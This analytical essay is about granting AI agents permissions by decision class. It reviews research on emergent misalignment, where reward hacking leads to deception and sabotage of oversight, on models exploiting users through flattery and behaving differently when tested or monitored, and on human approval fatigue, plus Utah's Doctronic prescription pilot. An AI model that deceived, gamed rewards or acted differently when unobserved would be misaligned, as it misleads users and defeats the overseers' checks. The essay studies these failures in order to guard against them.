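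Jose and Stastny found a clearer effect in Llama-3.3-70B, a larger model than either Olmo. They gave it 103 programming problems with faulty tests that it could pass only by hacking. Misconduct rose as the model learned to hack, but not in training runs where it never learned to. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI got results in between. When they trained a model to hack real programming tasks, they found more deception and sabotage of oversight, but not the broad malice that came from training on bad advice.

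### Prevention and repair

Anthropic's most effective remedy was inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that hacking is acceptable in this exercise. The model still learns to hack, but no longer learns that it is a model that breaks rules. Similarly, the insecure code in Betley's control was harmless because the users had a legitimate purpose. Dubiński and colleagues report that inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in Anthropic's study, and that the company has begun using it to train its Claude models. The method also worked for Jose and Stastny, but Golechha and colleagues measured no benefit.

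Jose and Stastny also tried to prevent the problem by training the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find faults. Afterwards, the model described hacking favourably and defended that view in debate. But when it learned to hack, its average misconduct score ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models not trained on the documents. The model's statements about hacking were therefore a poor predictor of how further training would change it.

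Training on harmless examples can remove some of the misalignment. After the insecure-code training, Wang and colleagues used about 200 harmless examples to eliminate misalignment on their tests. Dubiński and colleagues found that a model given good examples can still misbehave in particular contexts. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 80% safe recipes and 20% fish recipes that contained poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but it gave some when the questions mentioned fishing or the sea. When a user was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

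The gap was wider with code. A version of GPT-4o trained on 90% insecure code and 10% good conversation gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions, but to 25% when it had to format its answers like code. Further training on good examples narrowed the gap. After 10,000 of these examples, a model previously trained only on insecure code was misaligned in just 0.41% of its code-formatted answers, though that was still about ten times its rate on ordinary questions.

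A supplier's clean test results are therefore most reliable for the kinds of request it tested. If the agent learned to mislead customers in one unusual situation, such as disputes over marketplace sellers, tests on ordinary refunds may never reveal it.

### Does good conduct spread as well?

If bad conduct can spread from code to medical advice, good conduct might spread between tasks too. Khursheed and colleagues tested this with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. They used documents, then example answers, then reinforcement learning to teach it five rules, including being honest, avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation. After training, the model cheated less on short written tasks, such as writing a thank-you note that a grader would score by counting grateful phrases. But it cheated about as often as before on realistic programming tasks.

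Its conduct as an agent did not improve either. The researchers wrote three versions of the rules, each giving different reasons for following them. In a test of harmful actions by agents, models trained on two of the versions did slightly worse than the original model, and the third did about the same. Good conduct might still spread in larger models with more varied training. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) report in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* that Anthropic found more diverse safety training reduced misconduct.

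Eshuijs and colleagues also tested whether a model's safety scores predict how it behaves after further training. They trained 11 models to please simulated users, half of whom were easily led and rewarded the model for telling them what they wanted to hear. Most safety benchmarks did not predict which models would learn to exploit these users. Larger models were less likely to do so as a life coach (a correlation of −0.84 with size) but more likely to when giving general advice (+0.81). One benchmark, which measured flattery, did predict misconduct in the advice setting. This suggests that a safety test predicts misconduct best when it closely matches the kind the agent will have an incentive to commit.

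### What one lie says about other classes

These experiments partly support treating bad conduct as stronger evidence than good. Suppose one agent in 20 has a broad tendency to misbehave, like the first Olmo run, and gives a misaligned answer to 2.5% of ordinary requests. The other 19 do so 0.1% of the time. If the shop catches its agent giving one such answer, the probability that the agent has the broad tendency rises from 5% to 57%. One aligned answer lowers it only from 5% to 4.9%.

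After 100 honest answers in a row, the probability would fall to about 0.5%, assuming the bad agent also misbehaves on ordinary requests. If it behaves perfectly on those and badly only when it acts under pressure, like Anthropic's models after their safety training, the probability stays at about 5% however many honest answers to ordinary requests the shop collects.

Choosing the right tests can save a lot of checking. The first Olmo run framed a colleague 65% of the time, so three such tests would have about a 96% chance of catching it at least once. The shop would need about 124 ordinary questions for the same chance. It would therefore learn more about conduct from a few realistic temptations in each decision class than from thousands of routine refunds.

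Misconduct in one class is weaker evidence about the others than the insecure-code result suggests. Some misconduct stays local, as with the fish recipes. When Khursheed and colleagues trained the original gpt-oss-20b to hack programming tasks, its hacking rate rose from 3% to 38% on new problems of one kind, but only slightly on two other sets of tasks. The experiments also started from a known cause. Researchers trained a model on bad behaviour and looked for the consequences, whereas the shop sees one bad act and has to guess the cause, which could be a broad disposition or a quirk in how the model handles one error message.

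If the agent lies about a refund, the shop therefore has good reason to suspend its refund permission and test its conduct in every other class, but the lie doesn't establish that the agent lies in all of them. Betley's controls suggest that concealment and apparent intent matter, so the shop should react less severely to a mistaken refund that the agent reports than to one it hides. Good conduct should count mainly towards the class where the shop observed it, as Hartshorne and May's honesty tests suggest for children.

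### How closely this resembles ordinary use

Handling a refund doesn't normally train an agent the way these models were trained, so one lie to a customer won't make it worse at closures. The insecure-code experiment used thousands of consistently bad examples, which no shop would choose as training data. When Wang and colleagues used ordinary human-written data instead, broad misalignment appeared only if the training had made the model slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

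Reward hacking is closer to ordinary practice, because developers do train agents with imperfect graders. But Anthropic told its models about the hacks, and developers would normally try to fix a task once they noticed models cheating on it. The experiments show that misconduct can spread in this way, but they can't be used to estimate how many commercial agents have the problem.

The shop could create a similar risk itself if it retrained its agent on customer ratings. Customers give high marks to an agent that grants refunds they aren't owed or assures them a late parcel is on its way. Like the models that Eshuijs and colleagues trained, the agent might learn which customers respond to this with high ratings. A shop that retrains its agent in any such way should treat the retrained agent as a new version and retest its conduct, even in decision classes the ratings didn't cover.

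### Records earned under test

An agent's record is less informative if the agent behaves well because it suspects a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese press account of the research, models sometimes behave differently when monitored.

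Suppose the shop runs 299 trial requests and finds no misconduct, which would normally put the upper bound on the rate at 1%. If the agent suspected a test in nine out of ten of them and always behaves well when it does, only about 30 requests show how it behaves when it doesn't, and the upper bound on its misconduct rate in those cases is 9.5%. If it suspected a test every time, the trial would give no bound for those cases. Estimates of competence should be adjusted in the same way only if the agent works less carefully when it thinks nobody will check.

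Misconduct during a test still counts, though it can be hard to interpret, because an agent may break a rule believing that the situation is invented and nobody can be harmed. That belief can be wrong. Khursheed and colleagues mention a Claude model that kept attacking real targets because it had convinced itself they were simulated. An agent that behaves worse when it thinks a situation is unreal could therefore be dangerous in real work that merely looks odd.

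Live decisions are better evidence than staged ones, especially if staff check a random sample after the agent has acted, so that the agent can't tell from a request whether anyone will review it. The shop can afford to do this with small refunds. Before doing the same with account closures, it would need a way to restore any account the agent closed by mistake.

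## How people extend trust and approve actions

The shop's manager decides what the agent may do, and most of her evidence comes from her staff's approvals and rejections of its decisions. A bad week of closures may change her mind about refunds, and her staff may approve a closure without reading it. Psychologists have studied how one unreliable device affects people's trust in other devices, mostly using simulated aircraft. More recently, Anthropic has published figures on how often people approve the actions its coding agent, Claude Code, proposes.

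### One unreliable aid among several

When a car's adaptive cruise control fails, the driver may keep trusting the car's other automatic systems or begin to doubt them all. *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez et al., 2022) calls the first strategy component-specific trust and the second system-wide trust. Granting an agent permission by decision class suits a manager whose trust is component-specific, which Lee and See call high functional specificity.

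In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Keller and Rice (2009) tested whether people judge automated aids separately or as one system. Their 36 participants tracked a moving target, as if flying a drone, while watching two gauges for faults. Each gauge had an automated aid, and the two aids differed in reliability. Participants seemed to form one estimate of reliability for the whole system, so the worse aid reduced their trust in the better one.

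*What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016) describes a study by Keller and Rice, *System-wide versus component-specific trust using multiple aids* (2009). The study's aids were 100%, 85% or 75% reliable. Its sample was small and came from one university, and there were only two gauges, so the unreliable aid made up half the system.

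In later experiments, the bad aid made up a smaller share of the system. With four gauges, one poor aid still reduced trust in the other three, and extra information and feedback mostly failed to prevent this. *Using System-Wide Trust Theory to Reveal the Contagion Effects* (Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark, 2013) describes an experiment with eight gauges, in which one aid was 70% reliable and the other seven were perfect. The unreliable aid still reduced participants' trust in the perfect ones. False alarms did more damage than missed faults. *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice, 2013) reports this pattern for both compliance (acting when an aid raises an alarm) and reliance (assuming all is well when it doesn't).

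The shop's agent makes similar mistakes when it accuses an honest customer of fraud or pays a dishonest one. If the gauge results apply, the false accusations would lower the manager's trust in the agent's address changes more than the missed frauds would, even if the missed frauds cost more.

Rice and colleagues also ran two surveys. They asked 94 Americans to imagine a flight and 120 others to imagine a trip in a rental car. Some of the flight group read that the oxygen masks dropped by mistake, and some of the car group read that the low-fuel light was faulty. People who read about a failure also reported less trust in unrelated devices, such as the landing gear or the antilock brakes. But the main statistical test averaged trust over all five devices, including the failed one. The loss of trust also varied a lot between devices, so people distinguished between them to some extent. The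 surveys measured opinions about imaginary trips. In 2022, Lopez et al. still considered it unresolved whether users discriminate between subsystems.

In the gauge experiments, distrusting the good aids was a mistake, because one aid's failures did not predict another's. The shop's agent uses one model for everything, so a run of bad closures is some evidence about refunds, though 10,000 checked refunds should far outweigh it. Written permissions for each class of decision help because the manager has to find a problem with refunds before she suspends the agent's permission to issue them.

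### Guessing what else a model can do

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how people generalise from one answer to another. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The study collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 benchmark tasks, ranging from law to logic puzzles.

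For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. The researchers therefore trained a small language model to find pairs that would change people's estimates, and showed participants more of those. The model could partly predict the changes from the text of the questions.

A better model can produce worse results if people misjudge what it can do. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can only do arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus. A user who tests the second model may reasonably conclude that it can do all three. If she has 100 questions of each kind, she gives the first model only the arithmetic questions and gets 100 right answers. She gives the second model all 300 questions and gets 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones. If each right answer adds 1 point and each wrong answer subtracts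 *c* points, the first model scores 100 and the second scores 200 − 100*c*, so the second does worse whenever *c* is above 1.

The researchers found the same reversal when they combined the survey responses with real models' results. Larger models did better on the questions people would have given them when mistakes did little harm, but when mistakes did serious harm, larger models such as GPT-4 could do worse, because a few good answers had made people overconfident. GPT-4 is several generations old, so the result doesn't show where current models fail. The reasoning still applies to any model whose failures are hard to predict from its successes.

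*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tested whether people carry beliefs about one AI from task to task. In the experiment, 240 people worked with a simulated assistant on grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures. The researchers scripted its answers so that its accuracy on each task was fixed. In each of 30 trials, a participant chose whether to accept the assistant's answer or act independently.

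Someone who finished one task believing the assistant was 10 percentage points more accurate began the next expecting it to be 3 to 4 points more accurate. If good refunds raised the manager's estimate of the agent from 70% to 95%, she would therefore expect about 8 to 10 points more from it on closures before seeing it handle any. Biswas and colleagues treat this as irrational, since a rational user would start afresh. That seems too strict, because models that do well at one kind of work usually do well at others. The carry-over is a mistake only if it is larger than the true relationship between the tasks justifies, and a manager with one agent cannot easily measure that relationship.

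Participants also revised their estimates too slowly within a task, by about half as much as Bayes' rule required. Suppose the manager expects 90% of closures to be right, with as much confidence as if she had already seen 10 of them, and then sees the agent get only 5 of the next 10 right. Her estimate should fall to 70%, but at half speed it would fall only to 80%, so she would still be too optimistic about closures because of what she had expected from refunds.

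*The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a theoretical analysis, argues that strong benchmark results can lead people to expect gains on untested tasks, and that repeated use doesn't fully correct this error. A bad experience with one AI can also make people distrust other companies' products. Biswas and colleagues cite an experiment by Manoli and colleagues in which people who saw one AI behave harmfully came to distrust AI systems in general. They generalised less from one person's bad behaviour to other people.

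### Consultants on a task GPT-4 got wrong

Expertise does not reliably protect people from relying on AI where it fails. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026; first circulated in 2023) reports an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. They worked without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts.

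On 18 small tasks in developing and launching a product, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced work of about 40% higher quality than those without it. The researchers also gave consultants a business case designed to be too hard for GPT-4, which they could solve only by combining a spreadsheet with interview notes. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants reached the right answer, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups with GPT-4.

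A current model might well solve that case, and a single task chosen because GPT-4 failed at it can't show how often AI misleads consultants in ordinary work. But judging by the group without AI, most consultants could have found the answer themselves, and some did worse because they had help. The shop's staff could likewise decide closures well alone but less well after seeing the agent's recommendation, so an employee's skill at closures isn't enough to show that her approvals can be trusted.

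### What users of Claude Code approve

Claude Code can edit files and run commands on a developer's computer. By default, it used to ask for approval before each such action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and warns of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August 2026, the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). When Claude Code presented a whole plan, users rejected it 39% of the time. Users may read plans more carefully, but plans may also be wrong more often or contain more to disagree with.

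Many users stopped answering permission prompts one at a time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved every action in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people who had reached 750 sessions. The comparison covers only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so those who reached 750 sessions before the study appeared in February averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start.

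Others wrote standing rules. As of June 2026, 5% of active users of the command-line version had a rule allowing any shell command, and another 43% had rules almost as broad, such as allowing any Python program. Because a Python program can delete files or send data to a stranger, such a rule is in practice permission for the whole agent, even though it looks like permission for a decision class. Requiring approval for each action can therefore lead people who get tired of the prompts to grant the broadest permission of all.

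Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, uses a second AI model to block risky actions and let the rest proceed. In an early test on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions, this classifier missed 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said or approved as consent. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The shop's staff could make the same mistake by treating approval of one unusual closure as permission for all similar ones.

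### What an approval rate measures

An employee who approves a decision may have checked it and found it correct, or may not have checked it at all. If an agent's error rate is *e*, reviewers catch a share *c* of the errors, and they never reject a correct decision, the approval rate is 1 − *ec*. Agents with very different error rates can therefore have the same approval rate.

| Agent's error rate | Errors that reviewers catch | Approval rate |
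|---|---|---|
| 3% | 100% | 97% |
| 6% | 50% | 97% |
| 30% | 10% | 97% |

The approval rate also rises when reviewers become careless. If the agent's error rate stays at 5% and the staff's catch rate falls from 60% to 20%, approvals rise from 97% to 99%. A shop that extended permission based on approvals would do so just as its checks stopped working. This is a weakness in Schachter's system for game studios, where twelve approvals in a row can be enough to meet its thresholds. An agent with a 10% error rate has a 28% chance of getting twelve straight approvals from perfect reviewers, but an 85% chance from reviewers who catch 13.6% of errors.

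That catch rate comes from an experiment reported in Anthropic's August announcement. The company paid 1,053 professional testers to work with Claude Code and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which could not run. Only 143 testers blocked it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, and testers caught only six that it missed, so adding the testers' review to the classifier would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

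Developers would probably be more careful with their own code than the testers were with a mock project, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in showing that its new default was safe. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. But the drop during a session is hard to explain except by declining attention, because the command was equally dangerous whenever it appeared.

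Public records of code review show a similar trend over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 repeat reviewers through 11,429 reviews of code changes proposed by AI agents. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%. Approval of changes written by people did not rise over the same months, and the agents' changes did not become shorter.

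Yu and colleagues think habit explains the rise in approvals better than justified trust, because reviewers who approved more also commented less. But reviewers also have less to say about code with fewer faults, and all four of the main agents received updates during the study. The researchers did not directly measure whether the code improved. They also found that approvals rose with experience rather than with the date, but each reviewer's experience increases over time, so the two are hard to separate. Without an independent check on the code, it is impossible to tell from the data whether the reviewers were learning or losing interest.

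### Planted errors and blind reviews

The shop could test how carefully its staff review closures by planting known errors among them and setting up the system so that approving one has no effect. Suppose staff catch 40 of 100 planted errors and reject 3% of the agent's real decisions, all correctly. The agent's error rate is then about 3% ÷ 0.4, or 7.5%. Because 100 planted errors give only a rough estimate of the catch rate, the agent's true error rate could plausibly be from 6% to 10%. At five planted errors a week, the test would take 20 weeks.

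The estimate is accurate only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. A request to delete every customer's account would be too easy to catch and would make staff look more attentive than they are. The best errors to plant are the agent's own past mistakes with the customers' details changed. Staff should know that the shop runs such tests, but not which cases are tests.

A blind second review can use real cases instead of invented ones. Another employee takes a random sample of closures and decides each case from the original request, without seeing the agent's decision or the first reviewer's verdict. This avoids the influence that may have misled the consultants. When the employee and the agent disagree, someone has to establish who was right.

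Suppose the first reviewer caught 12 errors in 500 closures and the second found 15, including 6 that the first had caught. The first reviewer therefore caught 40% of the errors that the second found. If she caught the same share of all errors, there were about 30, and the agent's error rate was 6%, although she had approved 97.6% of its decisions. The estimate is rough because the numbers are small. It will also be too low if some errors are hard for anyone to spot, since both reviewers will then miss the same ones.

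Reviewing 500 closures twice is a lot of work for a class with 50 a week, so the shop might do this double review once, before granting permission, and use planted errors afterwards.

### From approving actions to monitoring them

Anthropic interprets the growth in automatic approval more favourably. In its February study, new users interrupted Claude Code in 5% of turns (stretches of work between a user's messages), while more experienced users did so in about 9%. Interruptions should have fallen if people had stopped paying attention. Anthropic concludes that experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, and argues that requiring approval of every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

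The agent's improvement may also have justified more trust. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, and interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded, and Anthropic's staff know more about the product than most customers do.

The increase in interruptions is weaker evidence of careful monitoring than it seems. People who approve each action in advance have little need to interrupt, so they would interrupt more after switching to automatic approval even if they paid no more attention. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks. Across all users, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons in the same proportions,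 they correct the agent in only about 3% of turns, and nobody knows how many dangerous actions they miss.

Both readings could be true, each for different people or for the same person at different times of day. The planted-command experiment tested approval prompts, so it can't show how well people monitor an agent they have allowed to run. A fair comparison would plant the same errors in both conditions and count the errors that people stopped before harm occurred.

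Monitoring also suits some kinds of work better than others. Anthropic notes that developers can test and compare code before releasing it, whereas checking an agent's work in other fields may take as much expertise as doing it. An employee watching a log can't interrupt a refund that takes one second. The shop could catch a wrongful account closure if it suspended accounts for 30 days before deleting them and assigned someone to check them.

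## AI systems permitted to act by kind of decision

In early 2026, patients in Utah began asking an AI system to renew their prescriptions. Under the state's agreement with Doctronic, the start-up that runs the system, doctors at first approve every renewal. Later they check renewals that have already gone to the pharmacy, and eventually only a sample. The permission covers one kind of decision, renewing a drug that a clinician has prescribed. The state has published the contract, the objections to it and many of the changes that followed.

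Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, created in 2024, may set aside a state rule for one company for a limited time if the regulator for that field agrees. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which officials and the company signed in October 2025, sets out the terms for Doctronic. The state's licensing division promised not to penalise Doctronic for letting software authorise renewals, as long as the company followed its safety plan. The promise doesn't extend to anything else Doctronic offers.

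### From a pill bottle to the pharmacy

Suppose a patient takes lisinopril for high blood pressure and has run out of refills. She creates an account, proves her identity through an outside verification company and photographs the bottle or an old label. The system reads the drug, the dose and her name. It then checks Surescripts, a network with records of dispensed prescriptions. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it passes the case to a doctor.

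If the records match, the system asks the patient why she takes the drug, whether it is working, and whether she has had side effects. It also asks about allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. It compares her answers with clinical guidelines and, if it approves the renewal, authorises a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days. Medical Economics (2026) reported that each renewal costs $4 and that patients whose requests the AI doesn't approve can have a free video visit.

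The system can't start a new drug or change a dose, and the patient must see a clinician after a limited number of renewals. These limits rule out many dangerous mistakes, but they also give the system fewer options than a doctor has. A doctor who learned that the patient felt dizzy might lower the dose, while the system can only renew the old dose or pass the case on. Its typical harmful mistake would therefore be to continue a treatment that should have changed.

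Patients can ask for a doctor at any point, and pharmacists can send a Doctronic physician any renewal they have doubts about. The system must also refer cases to a doctor if they are too complex, contain conflicting information or suggest that the drug is causing complications. The agreement refers to "predetermined safety thresholds" for complexity but doesn't give them, so readers can't tell from it which patients a doctor would see.

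The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that the agreements give companies nothing to gain by escalating less. The free video visits seem to contradict this. Each one uses a doctor's time, and Doctronic's proposal priced an ordinary visit at $39. A company that charges $4 for a renewal therefore has some reason to want fewer free visits, even if it never acts on it.

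### The drugs on the list

The agreement allows renewals only of listed drugs. The list has 192 numbered entries under nine headings.

| Heading | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Inflammation and pain | 50 | Ibuprofen, asthma inhalers, prednisone |
| Cardiovascular | 42 | Atorvastatin, lisinopril, flecainide |
| Digestion and nutrition | 32 | Omeprazole, vitamin D |
| Mental and brain health | 21 | Sertraline, donepezil |
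| Women's health | 15 | Contraceptive pills, estradiol |
| Metabolic | 12 | Metformin, levothyroxine |
| Eyes | 8 | Latanoprost, timolol |
| Men's health | 7 | Finasteride, sildenafil |
| Blood clotting | 5 | Apixaban, clopidogrel |

The list leaves out controlled substances, injections and short courses of antibiotics. Before the launch, Doctronic also dropped several drugs that Utah clinicians considered risky when they reviewed its proposed list. Michelle Mello, a health-law professor quoted in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, judged that most of the remaining drugs were low risk.

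The headings group drugs mainly by the body part or condition they treat, which is convenient for a pharmacist but a poor guide to danger. Under "cardiovascular", atorvastatin, a common cholesterol pill, appears with flecainide, a heart rhythm drug that the state later removed as too risky. Under "inflammation and pain", an allergy tablet appears with prednisone, a steroid that can cause serious harm if someone takes it for too long. The online shop would make a similar mistake if it put every action involving a customer's account into one class, because changing a newsletter setting and closing the account would share a record.

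### Three phases of review

In phase one, a doctor licensed in Utah reviews each of the AI's decisions before a renewal goes to the pharmacy. Under the signed agreement, this phase covered the first 250 patients. In phase two, for the next 1,000 patients, the AI sends renewals directly to the pharmacy and doctors review every decision afterwards. In phase three, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month, analyse escalated cases every quarter and review the whole system every year.

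As defined earlier, Doctronic's system has no permission to act in phase one, because a person approves every action first. Permission begins in phase two, when a doctor reviews decisions afterwards and can correct a mistake but not prevent it. Reviewing afterwards is more defensible for renewals than for many other decisions. The patient has taken the drug before, so the first tablet from the new bottle is unlikely to harm her, and a doctor who finds a mistake the next day can call her. Later review protects her less if her circumstances have changed, for instance if she has started another drug that interacts dangerously with the renewed one.

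Sampling is a much weaker check. Suppose that in phase three the AI renewed 2,000 prescriptions a month and ten were unsafe. A 5% sample would miss all ten about 60% of the time, and a 10% sample about 35% of the time. Over several months, doctors would probably find at least one, but by then dozens of patients could have received unsafe renewals. Sampling higher-risk drugs more heavily would find dangerous mistakes sooner, but the agreement doesn't require it.

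The agreement names three measures for phase one: how many eligible requests the AI approves, how often doctors agree with it, and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy. Only the second is evidence that the decisions are right. A reckless system would also have a high approval rate. The agreement sets no pass mark for any of the measures, so the state has to decide how much disagreement is too much after seeing the results.

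All three measures for moving to the next phase concern competence or service. Doctronic's software also checks conversations for invented answers and departures from the task, and a language model reviews every interaction, but the measures don't include these findings. If the system told a patient it had checked her records when the query had failed, a doctor might still agree with the renewal, and the agreement rate would not fall.

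### Whether to count patients or drugs

News reports differed on the first phase. Medical Economics reported that doctors would review the first 250 decisions in each drug class, while Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program* described 250 refills in all. The signed agreement set the first phase at 250 patients, whichever drugs they took. It didn't require a separate count for each drug class, though Doctronic may have planned to do more than required.

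If 250 patients each have one renewal, spread evenly over the 192 drugs on the list, there are about 1.3 cases per drug and six or seven for the five clotting drugs combined. If the AI handled all 250 cases without a mistake, including seven for clotting drugs, the 95% upper bound on its error rate would be 1.2% for the whole list but 35% for the clotting drugs.

Real demand is uneven, so the problem is worse for uncommon drugs. If a drug accounts for one renewal in 500, there is a 61% chance that none of the first 250 patients needs it. The AI could then finish phase one with permission to renew a drug that no doctor had seen it handle.

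The state has since changed the rule so that, by October 2026, each medication group advanced separately, once pharmacies had filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the office had given its approval. If the groups are the nine headings on the list, the first phase now requires at least 2,250 reviewed prescriptions instead of reviews for 250 patients. Requiring 250 prescriptions for each drug would bring the total to about 47,500.

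A clean record of 250 cases in the clotting group would average 50 for each of its five drugs, with an upper bound of about 6% for each. The same record in the cardiovascular group would average only six cases per drug. If one cardiovascular renewal in 100 were for flecainide, the group could advance after two or three flecainide cases, because statins and blood-pressure pills would supply most of the record. So the new rule reduces the problem of averaging across different decisions, but it still depends on how similar the drugs in a group are.

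Requiring 250 renewals per group also delays rare groups. Suppose Doctronic handled 500 renewals a month and eye drugs made up 3% of them. That group would need almost 17 months to reach 250, which is longer than the pilot's first term. The state can reasonably accept the delay because it takes some of doctors' time but exposes nobody to an unchecked decision. To shorten the wait, the state could let small groups use some evidence from similar drugs, as in partial pooling. For example, it could sensibly use records for one glaucoma drop to judge another, but not records for contraceptive pills.

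The count also changed from patients to filled prescriptions. Requests that the AI refuses or escalates don't produce a filled prescription, so they no longer help a group advance. This puts the emphasis on approvals, where the dangerous mistakes are, rather than on easy refusals. But one patient may fill several prescriptions in the same group, and a mistake about her kidneys or allergies could affect all of them, so 250 prescriptions may amount to fewer than 250 independent cases.

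### The first results

After about three months, doctors were still approving every renewal, according to *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a public status page from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. That is reassuring about the service as a whole, but it is weak evidence of how the AI would do alone, since doctors would have stopped any dangerous renewal they noticed.

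When its system and its doctors disagreed, Doctronic also rated the cases as no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides that officials prepared for the state's medical licensing board, adds that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, and that the system tended to be too cautious.

Some renewals are matters of judgement, so comparing the AI's disagreement rate with the doctors' own is fairer than expecting perfect agreement. But equal rates can conceal different kinds of disagreement. Two doctors might disagree in 10% of cases because those cases are borderline, while an AI that disagrees with them equally often might, in a few of its disagreements, have missed a drug interaction that either doctor would have caught. The risk ratings help to distinguish these kinds of disagreement, although the state at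 first relied on the company's analysis. It has since arranged an independent evaluation.

The reviewers had to hold a Utah licence, but the contract doesn't require them to be independent of Doctronic, and it refers to the company's in-house physicians. They reviewed decisions the AI had already made, so inattentive reviewers could have raised the rate of agreement with the AI. The contract doesn't require a blind second review that would reveal this.

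Utah requires Doctronic to report the AI's agreement with doctors separately for approvals and refusals. A single combined rate could be high even if the AI missed every unsafe request. If 40 of 1,000 requests were unsafe and the AI approved all 1,000, it would still agree with a perfect doctor 96% of the time.

Too much caution is safer than too little, but a patient whose renewal is delayed may go without a drug she needs. Caution also limits what the system's record can prove, because a system that passes difficult cases to doctors mostly approves easy ones. If Doctronic later adjusted the system to escalate less, the system would begin deciding kinds of cases that its record doesn't cover, even though the drugs and written rules stayed the same.

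An outside team also attacked the system and found weaknesses that a malicious user might exploit. The state concluded that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely and that fixed barriers prevented the system from dispensing controlled substances. The average patient has little reason to deceive the system, so ordinary renewals provide almost no evidence of how it handles someone with a reason to, such as a patient who wants more of a drug than her doctor would allow.

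### The licensing board's objections

Doctors' organisations objected from the start. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that clinical decisions made without appropriate physician oversight put patients at risk. In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately.

In its letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only once the system was live. Its main medical argument was that each renewal is an occasion to adjust the dose, look for side effects and new interactions, and ask whether the drug still works, rather than a routine administrative step. Patients who keep renewing without that assessment could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

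The board objects to the decision class itself. Doctronic's proposal describes renewals as mostly repetitive work that follows guidelines, while the board considers each one a new clinical judgement. Each description fits some patients. A healthy 30-year-old on an allergy tablet may need only a refill, while an 80-year-old on a blood thinner and five other drugs may need a new treatment plan. Permission to handle "renewals" covers both patients unless the escalation rules reliably separate them.

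The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that the system asks the clinical questions the board wanted, and that a doctor was approving every renewal. It invited the board to examine the data and help assess future proposals.

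The reply was a good answer to the demand for immediate suspension, because in phase one a patient had at least as much protection as when a doctor renews a prescription from a queue. It was a weaker answer to the board's concern about what would happen when doctors stopped approving renewals, because it confirmed that phase three would allow partly autonomous renewals with random checks. The pilot is supposed to find out whether an AI's questions can replace a doctor's assessment, so neither side could settle that in April.

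The board also had less power than a hospital's medical staff, because it only advises the state. Officials have since set up regular meetings with a working group from the board and begun presenting proposals to it before approval. That should let the board object to a drug or a rule while it is still easy to change.

### Rules for particular drugs

Two weeks later, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed more detailed rules in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026). Its first question was whether the AI should have to obtain a patient's medical record. Surescripts can show that a pharmacy dispensed a drug, but not that a blood test last month revealed failing kidneys or that a hospital told the patient to stop taking the drug.

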